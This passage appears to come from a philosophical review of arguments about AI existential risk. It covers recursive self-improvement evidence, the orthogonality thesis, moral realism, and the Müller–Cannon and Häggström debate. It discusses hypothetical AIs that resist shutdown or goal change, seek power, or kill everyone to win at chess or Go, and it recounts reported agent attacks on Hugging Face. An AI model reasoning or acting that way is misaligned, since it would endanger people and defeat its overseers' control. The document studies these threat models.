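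Shortages of computing power, or compute, could also keep r down. Researchers need compute to train models and test ideas, so adding more researchers, human or artificial, may achieve little if they all have to wait for the same machines. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether research labour can replace compute. The baseline estimates suggest that it can, but estimates that account for the growing size of frontier experiments suggest that labour and compute have to grow together. In that case, self-improvement through software alone would stall.

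*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) considers such a software-driven loop, in which the stock of compute stays roughly constant, and notes that r would be higher if compute and data grew as well. AI already helps to design chips and might eventually automate much of their production. But factories and power stations take time to build, so a loop that includes hardware could have a higher r and still start slowly.

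The newest evidence comes from AI companies themselves. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported that Anthropic based its 26 per cent estimate for August on ratings by its own models and put the share for February at under 1 per cent. People still supervised the work. In a separate experiment, Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*). Claude matched the researchers' judgment 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

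These figures weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 claim that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, but they don't show that a runaway process has begun. If Claude completed 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. Even at 90 per cent, it would be at most ten times as fast. In practice Claude also speeds up work that people lead, but according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic did not believe in August that its research was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

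METR's assessment in November found a larger effect on the models themselves. Williams reports that, according to the assessment, Anthropic's models had improved on benchmarks at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, and most of the current acceleration was probably due to AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and says that this has not happened and is not inevitable. But AI could speed up research substantially before it can do all of it, and in May METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking this possibility. METR also thought the report's survey of how staff used the models was weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

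A year of data would hardly show whether r is above 1. In the table, the three values of r give capabilities of 1.56, 1.65 and 1.78 after one year, a small difference compared with the uncertainty in any measure of AI capability. By the third year, the highest capability is more than five times the lowest. Someone waiting for clear evidence that r was above 1 might get it only when there was little time left to act.

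Even if Thorstad is right about r, superintelligence might still arrive. The hypothesis he rejects involves machines that surpass people by several orders of magnitude, and Chalmers imagined one at least as far beyond the smartest human as that human is beyond a mouse. A system could greatly exceed the best people in nearly all cognitive work without going that far. A short burst of rapid growth before the slowdown Thorstad expects might produce such a system, and so might decades of ordinary progress.

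### Direction, speed and scale

Williams thinks people should judge the direction of AI forecasts separately from their speed and scale. He examines the view that AI will soon automate most AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world soon afterwards. He is sceptical, partly because changes this large and fast are so rare. But he thinks the strongest objections show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and the effects on society more gradual. They don't show that AI will develop in a different direction. Since none of them is decisive, he thinks sceptics must take seriously the possibility that they are wrong.

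Thorstad's paper fits this description well. If he is right, the chance of superintelligence by 2030 might fall a great deal while the chance by 2100 barely changes. The mathematical results of 2026 mostly don't affect his argument, because he never denied that AI would improve. They are stronger evidence against the prediction that AI would stall well below the level of expert researchers, which is an objection about direction.

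Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that AI's effects will come slowly. They expect this even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly, so a breakthrough should not count against their view. A company first has to turn a model into a useful product. People then have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the obvious drawbacks. Almost a year after OpenAI added models to ChatGPT that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of users were using them on any given day.

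They deny on the same grounds that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence. They argue that many obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly distinguishes faster improvement in models from faster change in society, and suggests that better capabilities will remove fewer barriers to social change than people assume. However, delays in adoption would not stop a company from building a superintelligence years before most businesses had worked out what to do with it.

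Narayanan and Kapoor also say that AI's benefits and risks appear when people deploy it rather than when they develop it. This is mostly an objection to the claim that AI is dangerous, and it depends on what counts as deployment. Anthropic's staff already use its most capable models extensively for internal research. A misaligned system used this way could cause harm before hospitals or law firms adopt it. *AI is not normal technology* makes the related criticism that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, that doesn't show AI is like earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a note that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if somebody achieves recursive self-improvement.

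### Danger without superintelligence

If superintelligence never arrives, it can't cause a catastrophe, whatever its goals would have been. So someone who puts the chance of superintelligence this century at 1 per cent should put the chance that it causes a catastrophe this century at no more than 1 per cent, even if they are sure its goals would be terrible.

That calculation leaves out weaker systems, which worry some people who don't think superintelligence will arrive. Newport's example is a series of attacks in summer 2026 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. By his account, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities and ran many of them with dangerous features added, restrictions removed and poor containment. He blamed the company's recklessness on its pursuit of superintelligence. He expected more "cyber mayhem" if the companies didn't change course, but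 not extinction.

The attacks came from an experiment, so they also show that AI can do damage before anyone sells it as a product. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that letting agents act on outside computers is already deployment. Even so, slow adoption by businesses and governments did not prevent the attacks.

Anyone who argues that weaker systems could cause an existential catastrophe has to explain how. Thorstad notes that Carlsmith relies on fairly ordinary abilities, such as hacking, making money, influencing people and gaining access to weapons. Thorstad doesn't think anyone has shown in enough detail how these would lead to the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. For comparison, he cites growing agreement that even using every existing nuclear weapon to kill as many people as possible would probably fall far short of existential catastrophe. Slower progress would also give rival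 projects time to catch up with the leader, making it harder for a single system to take control.

Thorstad adds that distant threats are less urgent because later generations may be richer and better informed, and because safety research based on today's systems may not apply to their successors. Work on the logic-based expert systems of earlier decades, for example, might be of little use for deep learning. These are reasons to delay preparing for a superintelligence that is many decades away, but not for one that today's methods might produce within a few years.

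## Objections that greater intelligence brings better goals

Some people accept that superintelligence may arrive but expect anything so intelligent to have good goals. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung (2024) cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as an example. Aaronson argues that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany, and that most leading researchers soon left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler, unlike much of the German population. If intelligence helped Einstein to recognise what was wrong with Nazism, a far more intelligent machine should recognise what is wrong with killing everyone. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett see a similar unspoken assumption in attitudes to current AI, that better performance will make it safer.

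In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong lists scientists who are counterexamples to the claim that greater intelligence brings better goals, including Philipp Lenard, a Nobel laureate and committed Nazi, and Shirō Ishii, who directed Japan's wartime biological experiments on prisoners. But the examples for and against the claim are all people with human brains who grew up among other people. Even a strong link between intelligence and morality in humans might not carry over to machines.

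### The case for the orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The words "in principle" limit the claim to what could exist, and "more or less" allows for exceptions. Bostrom notes that a very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong says the thesis is false if taken literally, and defends a narrower version that excludes goals about the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex for the agent to use.

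Bostrom's main argument rests on his definition of intelligence as skill in finding means to an end. A planner works out what each available action would lead to and picks the one that best serves its goal. With a different goal, the planner would choose differently but could use the same methods. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* imagines aliens who pay a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of paperclips. A machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason the same way without the payment.

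Armstrong tries to show how such machines could exist. He starts with AIXI, a theoretical agent that is about as good as any agent can be at maximising whatever reward its designer chooses. No computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong imagines an agent like it designing a machine that could really be built and would pursue the same goal. Anyone who thinks such a machine is impossible has to believe that even this designer would fail. *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis* objects that AIXI's performance depends on the abstract computer that interprets its programs, so its intelligence is inseparable from a kind of body. This objection is a reason not to treat AIXI as a proof about real machines, but it doesn't show that intelligent machines with bodies would share any particular goal.

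Armstrong's argument about machines that people could build starts from the range of human goals, from those of saints to those of serial killers. If developers can build human-level AI at all, he thinks they could probably give it any goal that some person has had. He extends the argument to superintelligence with an *oracle*, a superintelligent system that does nothing but answer questions accurately. Someone could connect an oracle to a less intelligent machine with any goal. The machine would get from the oracle the action that best achieves its goal and then take it, so the combined system would be superintelligent and have that goal. Armstrong admits that his arguments make the thesis more likely for machines people could build but do not prove it.

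The thesis also gets support from Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without a desire. If Hume was right, no discovery could by itself give a machine a new final goal. But Bostrom says the thesis does not depend on Hume's view, and describes three ways the thesis could be true even if some beliefs do motivate on their own. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs. It might never acquire those beliefs, even if it is extremely intelligent. Or it might work so differently from a human mind that it has nothing like beliefs and desires.

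### Possible minds and likely minds

People read the thesis in two ways. On the weak reading, minds with almost any combination of intelligence and goals are possible. On the strong reading, intelligence and goals are unrelated in the minds people will actually build, so learning that a machine is highly intelligent gives no evidence about its goals. The arguments above mostly support the weak reading, which tells us very little about what goals the machines people actually build will have.

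Some critics accuse defenders of the orthogonality thesis of arguing for a weak reading, that a superintelligence could have almost any goal, and then relying on a strong one, that every goal is equally likely. If the strong reading were true and few goals were compatible with human survival, catastrophe would look almost certain. But showing that many goals are possible does not show that they are equally likely, especially when developers are trying to choose among them. The thesis's name adds to the confusion because statisticians often call uncorrelated variables orthogonal. In his paper on the thesis, Bostrom also claims that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with human-like values. That may be true, but it does not follow from the thesis and needs its own evidence.

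Defenders can reply that they only meant to rebut the idea that a superintelligence is guaranteed to be good. The online version of Armstrong's paper, *General purpose intelligence*, opens with a note that it targets the instinctive belief that a smart enough AI would work out the right morality. Armstrong wanted people who believed this to argue for it instead of assuming it. He described the thesis's relevance for AI designers as "mainly limited to a warning". Arbital presents the thesis as a claim about possible designs, and says that if developers get an AI's goals wrong, the AI "will not automatically decide to be nice instead". Some sceptics about AI risk accept this much, including the economist Bryan Caplan (2016), who agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

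This reply is fair to what Armstrong and Arbital wrote, but it doesn't help anyone who cites the thesis as evidence that bad goals are likely. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes more modestly that training a very capable system does not guarantee any particular final goal, such as human welfare, so people shouldn't be extremely confident before deploying it that it won't pursue power.

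Critics of the thesis also confuse the two readings. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which uses science fiction to study how robots and AI models should behave, reports data that appear to challenge the thesis. The data suggest that systems acquire common sense as they approach general intelligence, which would make the paperclip scenario unlikely. This is evidence about the systems people are building, but it doesn't settle whether a system designed differently could lack common sense.

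Aaronson is more careful and rejects what he calls the "practical version" of the thesis. In a remark quoted in *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, he says that anyone who accepts it can't see education and knowledge as ways to improve people morally. But education may improve people because they already care somewhat about others and learn what that requires of them. It might not improve a machine that started without that concern.

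A commenter on *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* gives a better reason to reject the strong reading: people would find some combinations of intelligence and goals much easier to build than others. *orthogonality is expensive* adds that full generality takes too many resources for goals and intelligence to be completely independent by default. The strong reading is therefore probably false, but this is reassuring only if the easier combinations include good goals. It makes the outlook worse if Bostrom is right that simple goals are easier to build in than human values. Much depends on how well training can instil values.

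### What the moral objection needs

Many people who expect a superintelligence to be good think it would discover moral truths much as it would discover truths in mathematics. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are real in this way, there is a "decent chance" that people and AI will agree about values. For that to protect humanity, four claims have to be true:

1. There are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks.
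2. A superintelligence would find them.
3. Finding them would motivate it to act on them, even against its other goals.
4. They favour the survival of humanity and its prospects.

The first claim is moral realism. Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which about 65 per cent of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism. If realism is false, a superintelligence would have no objective moral truths to find, though it might come to share human values in some other way. *Against Coercion* suggests that an AI might adopt the values that evolution produced in humans.

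*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that evolved intelligence can't be separated from values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. On this view, the paperclip story is unrealistic because it treats intelligence and values as completely separate. But even if the same were true of machines, it would mainly suggest that a machine would value its own survival, and so might resist being switched off.

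If the second claim fails, moral truths exist but the machine does not know them. Success in mathematics is weak evidence that a machine would discover moral truths, because a computer can check a proof and nobody has a comparable test for moral claims. Bostrom adds that an agent might be superb at planning and still lack a faculty needed to grasp moral facts. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but Bostrom points out that the man could still be an excellent planner.

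The third claim is the hardest for the objection to defend. Dung grants that a superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world, but it might not care about their conclusions. In his example, a football player who wants his team to win has a reason not to change that goal, because he might then join the other side. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips has the same kind of reason not to start caring about people, since it would then make fewer paperclips. Müller and Cannon object that a generally intelligent machine could reflect on its goals, as people do, but Dung replies that being able to revise a goal doesn't give the machine a motive to do so.

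A machine might still change its goals in some cases. Bostrom mentions that if others could inspect an agent's goals, it might adopt keeping its agreements as a final goal so that they would trust it. A machine that no longer needed anyone's cooperation would not have this reason. A commentary on the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig's *Fully Autonomous AI* points out that a machine might also change its goals without expecting to, because no agent has a perfect model of the world. There is no reason to expect goals changed by accident to be better.

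Moral internalism seems to supply the missing motive. According to its strong form, anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. About 41 per cent of the same specialists accepted internalism or leaned towards it, while 45 per cent favoured the opposite view. If opinions on realism and internalism were independent, about 27 per cent would favour both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower.

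Even strong internalism may not make a superintelligence safe. A professor of ethics could give excellent moral advice and feel no inclination to follow it. Most internalists accept that such people can exist, but deny that they are making genuine moral judgements. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence that said killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips would not have sincerely judged that killing was wrong, but everyone would still be dead. A stronger view, described on Arbital, is that nothing could understand what is right without being moved by it. That view contradicts the orthogonality thesis, but it protects people only if a machine without the motive would also be worse at planning and prediction.

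According to Dung, the philosopher Peter Railton thinks that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other, and cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths as support. If so, a superintelligence would usually, though not necessarily, develop appropriate moral abilities. Dung replies that abilities are not goals. This reply works if Railton means only that the machine would understand morality, but less well if responding to moral considerations includes caring about them. In that case the two sides disagree about how learning works, which studies of people can only partly settle.

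Dung's own evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward that its designers define. Designers can train a system to excel at maximising almost any reward, however pointless. Programs that play video games have learned to go round in circles because doing so earned points. Dung leaves open whether training with any reward could also produce the much wider abilities of a superintelligence. If only certain rewards could, intelligence and goals would be linked.

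Even a machine that accepted and followed the moral truth might not spare humanity. If the truth is that there should be as much happiness as possible, a superintelligence might replace people with beings that could get more happiness from the same resources. Dung remarks that if human extinction were morally good, people probably ought not to resist it. Extinction would still be an existential catastrophe by the usual definition. Nearly every moral view that people hold condemns killing everyone, which is some reason to think that killing everyone is wrong, but a weaker one because humans developed all those views.

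### Petersen's argument from learning goals

In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), the philosopher Steve Petersen describes how a machine could acquire good goals without discovering moral truths. He plays devil's advocate and argues mostly from claims Bostrom already accepts.

He begins with the difficulty of specifying a goal, which people usually treat as a reason to worry. Even "maximize paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that could never hold paper because the machine has used up all the paper and all the people. Programmers could not answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its final goal was.

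Learning a final goal looks impossible, for a reason Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If the machine changes its goal for a reason, it must be judging the goal by some further standard, and that standard was its real final goal. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and is not learning. Petersen answers that people do make vague final goals more precise. Dickens's Scrooge comes to value warm company over money, and most readers think he has learned something. Petersen thinks people refine their goals by looking for coherence, the best overall fit among their beliefs and goals, while treating all of them as open to revision. A machine whose goal both required and prohibited tiny paperclips would have to resolve the conflict the same way.

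Coherence is not enough to make an agent good. Petersen accepts that there might be a "coherent Caligula" who seeks to maximise suffering. He then argues that a coherent agent must also have consistent goals over time. He uses the philosopher Sharon Street's version of Parfit's example, a woman called Hortense who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows that she will be horrified when the day comes and will cancel, so she has to plot against her future self, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. This conflict makes her look less like one rational agent than like two.

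Software can copy itself, swap memories and rewrite its own personality, so a machine would not sharply distinguish its future self from a separate descendant. Bostrom similarly suggests that shared goals may be what unites such agents over time. A coherent machine would therefore try to make its goals consistent with those of all its successors.

Petersen adds that this consistency also extends backwards. The machine's designers aimed it at a goal, just as it aims its successors, so learning what they wanted would help it learn what its own goal is. It would work out why people want paperclips and make useful ones. If its designer was a mad scientist who wanted revenge on an office supply store, the machine would see that her goals had grown out of other people's. It would find no clear place to stop, so it would look for coherence among everyone's goals. Petersen thinks this is plausibly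 what ethical reasoning is.

The backward step is hard to defend. A machine has a reason to give its successors its own goals, because they will then do more to achieve those goals. It has no such reason to adopt its predecessors' goals, which might conflict with its own. A woman can understand exactly why her parents wanted her to become a doctor and still not want to be one. Petersen's later paper *Machines learning values* (2020) gives a case that counts against his earlier argument. Natural selection made sex rewarding because it leads to reproduction, but people have found ways to get the reward without reproducing.

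The argument works better if the machine is unsure what its goal is and treats its designers' intentions as the answer. Petersen's later paper discusses an example of Bostrom's in which an AI has to realise the values described in a sealed envelope. The AI would avoid harming people while it investigated what those values were, since harm would probably violate them. But its designers would first have to succeed in giving it that aim, so its good behaviour would result from their design and would not show that superintelligence brings good goals automatically.

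A machine might also acquire a complicated goal without reasoning about it. Training could leave it with preferences that nobody wrote down, much as people like sugar without having reasoned their way to it. Petersen considers a machine that learns from several rewards and suggests that balancing them would be a form of coherence reasoning. But the machine could balance its rewards without giving any weight to what people want. In a later paper, Petersen acknowledges that coherence has to start from goals a system already has, and that people wouldn't want a superintelligence to learn just any complex goal.

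Petersen identifies another gap in his own argument. Programmers might be able to specify the exact alloy, shape and size of one type of paperclip, and the goal of making as many as possible might be enough to produce a superintelligence. The machine would then have no vague goal to clarify, and Petersen says "we would still be in serious trouble". The commentary on Totschnig, who follows Petersen here, agrees that something both superintelligent and so rigid is difficult to imagine, but doubts that this proves it couldn't exist.

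Petersen estimated the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. By 2020 he described the argument as the best reassurance he could come up with, but a weak one.

### What a partial success would change

All these objections allow for superintelligence, since they depend on its intelligence improving its goals. They are less reassuring about weaker systems, because an AI might become good enough at hacking or military planning to be dangerous before it was wise enough to question its goals. If it also protected those goals from change, as Dung's football player would, becoming wiser later might make no difference.

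Even a refutation of the orthogonality thesis might not make a superintelligence safe. Armstrong distinguishes *incompleteness*, the claim that no superintelligence people design could have certain kinds of goal, from *convergence*, the claim that all of them would end up with one of a small set of goals. Incompleteness would refute the thesis, but plenty of dangerous goals might remain possible. Convergence would remove the danger only if those few goals were good. It would also have to hold even when the designers knew about the problem and wanted a different goal. Armstrong finds this very unlikely and repeats an online commenter's question about how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

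Even if the objection only partly succeeds, it lowers the risk in the earlier worked example, which had a 0.4 chance of bad goals and a 0.13 total chance of catastrophe. Suppose, using Petersen's 30 per cent, that there is a 0.3 chance that any superintelligence would automatically be ethical and harmless, and that the example's numbers hold if it would not. The chance of harmful bad goals falls to 0.7 × 0.4, or 0.28, and the total chance of catastrophe falls to 0.7 × 0.13, or 0.091.

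The total falls this far because an automatically ethical machine would also refuse to carry out its makers' bad intentions. *Against Coercion* likewise says that an AI of this kind would follow objective values whether or not its designers wanted it to. In the original example, ruling out bad goals still left a risk of 0.05 from machines that did what their makers intended. That risk would also disappear if every superintelligence were certain to be ethical and harmless. A critic who was 90 per cent sure of this would be left with a total of 0.013.

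## Whether the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses

Müller and Cannon reduce the standard argument to two premises, that superintelligence is a realistic prospect and that the orthogonality thesis is true. They think both premises are true on a charitable reading, but only because "intelligence" means something different in each, so they deny that the two together show any danger. An argument that changes the meaning of a word halfway through is invalid. For example, light things are easy to lift, and a pale blue piano is light in colour, but it doesn't follow that the piano is easy to lift.

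### General and instrumental intelligence

In the first premise, the "singularity claim", "intelligence" means the whole range of human mental abilities. Müller and Cannon call this *general intelligence*. A superintelligence would have the same kind of intelligence as people, but more of it.

The orthogonality thesis uses a narrower meaning, skill in finding means to an end, which Müller and Cannon call *instrumental intelligence*. Bostrom chose this meaning deliberately, because it matters most for predicting what a system would do. It comes from decision theory, in which a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility:

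EU(a) = Σ P(o|a) × U(o)

Here, a is an action, o is one of its possible outcomes, and P(o|a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes the action. U(o) is the outcome's utility, or how much the agent values it. For each action, the agent multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the results. A more intelligent agent thinks of better actions and predicts their outcomes more accurately. But U comes from outside the calculation, which gives the agent no way to judge whether U is worth pursuing.

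Müller and Cannon mark the two meanings with the letters g and i. Their version of the argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. AI with superhuman intelligence (g) is a realistic prospect, and people would not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence (i) can go with any goal.

Conclusion: AI with superhuman intelligence (g and i) poses an existential risk.

A defender might reply that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, so both premises apply to the same machine. Müller and Cannon answer that the orthogonality thesis would then hold for only part of the machine's intelligence. A car's engine can take it in any direction, but we can infer little from that about where a car with a driver will go. To make the argument valid, its defenders have to use one meaning of "intelligence" throughout, and Müller and Cannon argue that either choice would force them to give up a premise.

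### If both premises mean general intelligence

Müller and Cannon say that even a person brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on that goal and revise it, so a machine that greatly exceeds people in nearly all cognitive work should be able to do so too. A defender of the argument could reply that the machine can't reflect on its goals, that it can but never does, that it reflects on them but never revises them, or that it revises them but doesn't act on the new ones. Müller and Cannon find all four replies implausible, because people do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

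The human example shows that an intelligent being can do this, but not that every intelligent being would, or where its reflection would lead. When the two philosophers discussed the paper with readers online, one reader imagined an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both became far more intelligent without changing sides. The philosophers said they were assuming, at most, that the results of reflection would not be random. That assumption is too weak to show that people would be safe. A machine might reflect carefully and conclude, for reasons that would persuade any machine like it, that people had enslaved it.

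### If both premises mean instrumental intelligence

Müller and Cannon grant that a machine could have superhuman instrumental intelligence and nothing more, but they doubt that such a machine would threaten anyone. Game-playing programs already beat every human player, and they are harmless. A chess program has no information about the world beyond the board, or even about what the pieces look like.

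The computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer that works out that it would play better with more computing power and a secure supply of electricity. It might conclude that killing everyone was the safest way to keep winning. Müller and Cannon point out that the computer could reach these conclusions only by considering things outside the game. They call the set of things an agent treats as relevant its *frame*, and regard moving between narrower and wider frames as an important feature of general intelligence. For example, an adult playing chess with a young child may realise that the point is for both to enjoy it, and let the child win.

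Müller and Cannon compare the two kinds of intelligence to a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to follow his orders and stay alive, and his problem stays much the same throughout the battle. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the situation changes, and she may give up one battle to win the war. They ask why a machine that could think like the general would not also reflect on its own goals.

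Müller and Cannon's fullest illustration is AlphaGo+++, an imaginary, massively improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. It has superhuman instrumental intelligence and the goal of winning at Go. On their interpretation of the standard argument, it could have only four of the fourteen thoughts they list. The table below paraphrases some of those four and some of the other ten.

| Accessible to the machine | Not accessible |
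|---|---|
| I could rob a bank and pay my opponent to lose. | Winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery. |
| I can't win if someone turns me off. | Keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal. |
| More power over the world would help me achieve my goals. | Some things are more important than my winning at Go. |
| I should kill everyone, because that would improve my chances. | Killing everyone has negative utility, other things being equal. |

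Müller and Cannon think this division is arbitrary. But the thoughts on the left all concern the machine's instrumental goals, and each could help it win. The general who gives up a battle is also revising an instrumental goal, since she still wants to win the war. She would be doing something different if she asked whether her country should be fighting at all. Like her, a dangerous machine would have to rethink its instrumental goals on a very large scale, but that doesn't mean it would question its final goal.

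### Two possible repairs

Müller and Cannon consider whether defenders could save the argument by assuming relativism, the view that no goal is better than any other. A machine would then have nothing to discover by reflecting on its goals, however general its intelligence. Müller and Cannon reply that defenders have neither stated nor justified this assumption. It would also weaken the defenders' warning, because human extinction would be bad only according to the ethics of the person giving the warning, and nobody could discuss whether those ethics were better than any others.

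Olle Häggström calls this a straw man in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He is very sceptical about objective moral truths, yet discusses ethical questions almost every day. People who want humanity to survive can also agree to prevent its extinction without first deciding whether extinction is objectively bad.

The other repair is to assume that a machine could have moral insight without moral motivation, like Dung's superintelligent author of ethics papers. Müller and Cannon doubt this is possible. They also ask whether a superintelligence could lack motivation, and whether it would be dangerous if it did. But those questions are about a machine with no motivation at all, whereas the repair requires only that it lack *moral* motivation. AlphaGo+++ could be indifferent to morality and still be strongly motivated to win at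 Go.

### Häggström's reply

According to Häggström, instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He cannot think of any aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal, so he sees no need for a separate, general kind. A machine with the goal of turning the world into paperclips would need to understand engineering and human psychology to achieve that goal, and it might study ethics to predict how people would react.

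He agrees with Müller and Cannon that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, because otherwise it would lack an ability that people have. He also agrees that it would act on a revised goal, since a machine's goal is by definition what it acts towards. He thinks it is an open question how often it would reflect on its final goal, and that this may depend on its design. He disagrees with them about whether reflection would lead it to revise that goal.

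Suppose a paperclip maximizer wonders whether it would be better to preserve ecosystems. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so U in the formula still counts paperclips. It will normally keep that goal for the same reason Dung's football player does.

The same calculation can sometimes favour changing the goal. In an example from Häggström's 2021 book, a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximizer and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the maximizer refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If the maximizer obeys, the captor will maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. The maximizer rewrites its goal because that leads to more paperclips.

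Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, present cases of this kind as exceptions to the claim that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in every environment. They don't deny that each combination could survive in some environment. The exceptions give little support to Müller and Cannon, because the machine gives up its paperclip goal in order to serve that goal, not because it has recognised that ecosystems matter more.

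Häggström answers the AlphaGo+++ example by separating the ability to consider a claim from the ability to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider all fourteen thoughts in the example, because people can. But greater intelligence should make it less likely to accept false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. The claim that killing everyone has negative utility is also false if "utility" means wins at Go and the number of wins stays the same.

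In the online discussion, the authors said they meant utility in the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's sense, as a matter of pleasure and pain. Häggström's paper covers that reading too. AlphaGo+++ could work out that killing everyone would reduce the world's balance of pleasure over pain, and do it anyway because its goals concern only Go.

One reader tried to show what this would be like with a thought experiment. You are in a simulated world where the other inhabitants are not conscious, and all the real people are locked in secret prisons. If white wins a certain game of Go, everyone goes free, but if black wins, everyone is tortured forever. You would bribe or threaten the simulated player with the black stones, and you would think it absurd to lose for the sake of honour, though you would still understand honour and promises perfectly well. It took an elaborate story to put a human in this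 position, but AlphaGo+++ would be in it simply because it cared only about Go.

Häggström thinks his reasoning would fail if objective moral truths existed and any sufficiently intelligent agent would learn and obey them, a combination he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it, but admits that his case against it is partly circular. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximizer couldn't adopt a worthier goal. Häggström replied that a machine that did this had never been a paperclip maximizer, because its goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something better. This reply assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal, and the Tall Order would rule that out for most goals.

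Häggström can't exclude the Tall Order, so he accepts that it lowers the risk somewhat. His estimate of existential risk from AI over the next hundred years was still around 10 per cent.

### What a machine would judge its goals by

Müller and Cannon's argument works only if a machine can judge its final goal inadequate by some standard other than the goal itself. Häggström's calculation includes no such standard. Petersen's dilemma, that any further standard would turn out to be the machine's real final goal, makes the difficulty more general. In the online discussion, Müller and Cannon agreed that an agent might need some fixed goal to judge anything at all, and said they had no theory of how such judgments work. Without one, they can't show that reflection would lead a machine away from its final goal.

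People seem to manage without a theory, but they have many goals and can judge some of them by others. A banker who retrains as a teacher usually cared about children or being useful before she left the bank. Häggström suggests that people often don't know what their final goals are, if they have any, and try one way of life after another until something suits them. He sees a superintelligence's single-mindedness as a sign that it knows what it wants.

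Dung offers another explanation. If people's final goals are basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, then people don't revise their final goals either. This seems too simple, since hunger strikers sometimes refuse food until they die. But they do so for something else they care about, so their example doesn't show that anyone can judge all their goals at once without relying on any of them.

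Some readers objected that arguments about AI risk tend to assume a machine with an explicit and stable utility function, which not every machine need have. If training left a superintelligence with several vague or conflicting goals, it could use some of them to criticise the rest, as people do. The result would depend on its initial goals. A machine that cared a little about people might come to care more, or it might equally decide that this concern interfered with everything else it wanted, and drop it.

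There is also a dispute about whether an agent needs any standard to give up a goal. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. In the online discussion *a timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic gives a simplified version of one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it, and the wall stays unfinished. Southan and colleagues would say that she never failed to pursue a goal she had at the time, because she worked towards the goal on the first day and no longer had it on the second.

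The critic replied that Marian was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted the wall to be blue and chose something that would prevent it. Another commenter described the disagreement as one between two ways for an agent to score the future. Suppose V₀ is the agent's goal now, V₁ and V₂ are its goals at two later times, and s₁ and s₂ are the states of the world at those times.

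Scoring by the present goal: V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂)

Scoring by the goals it will have then: V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂)

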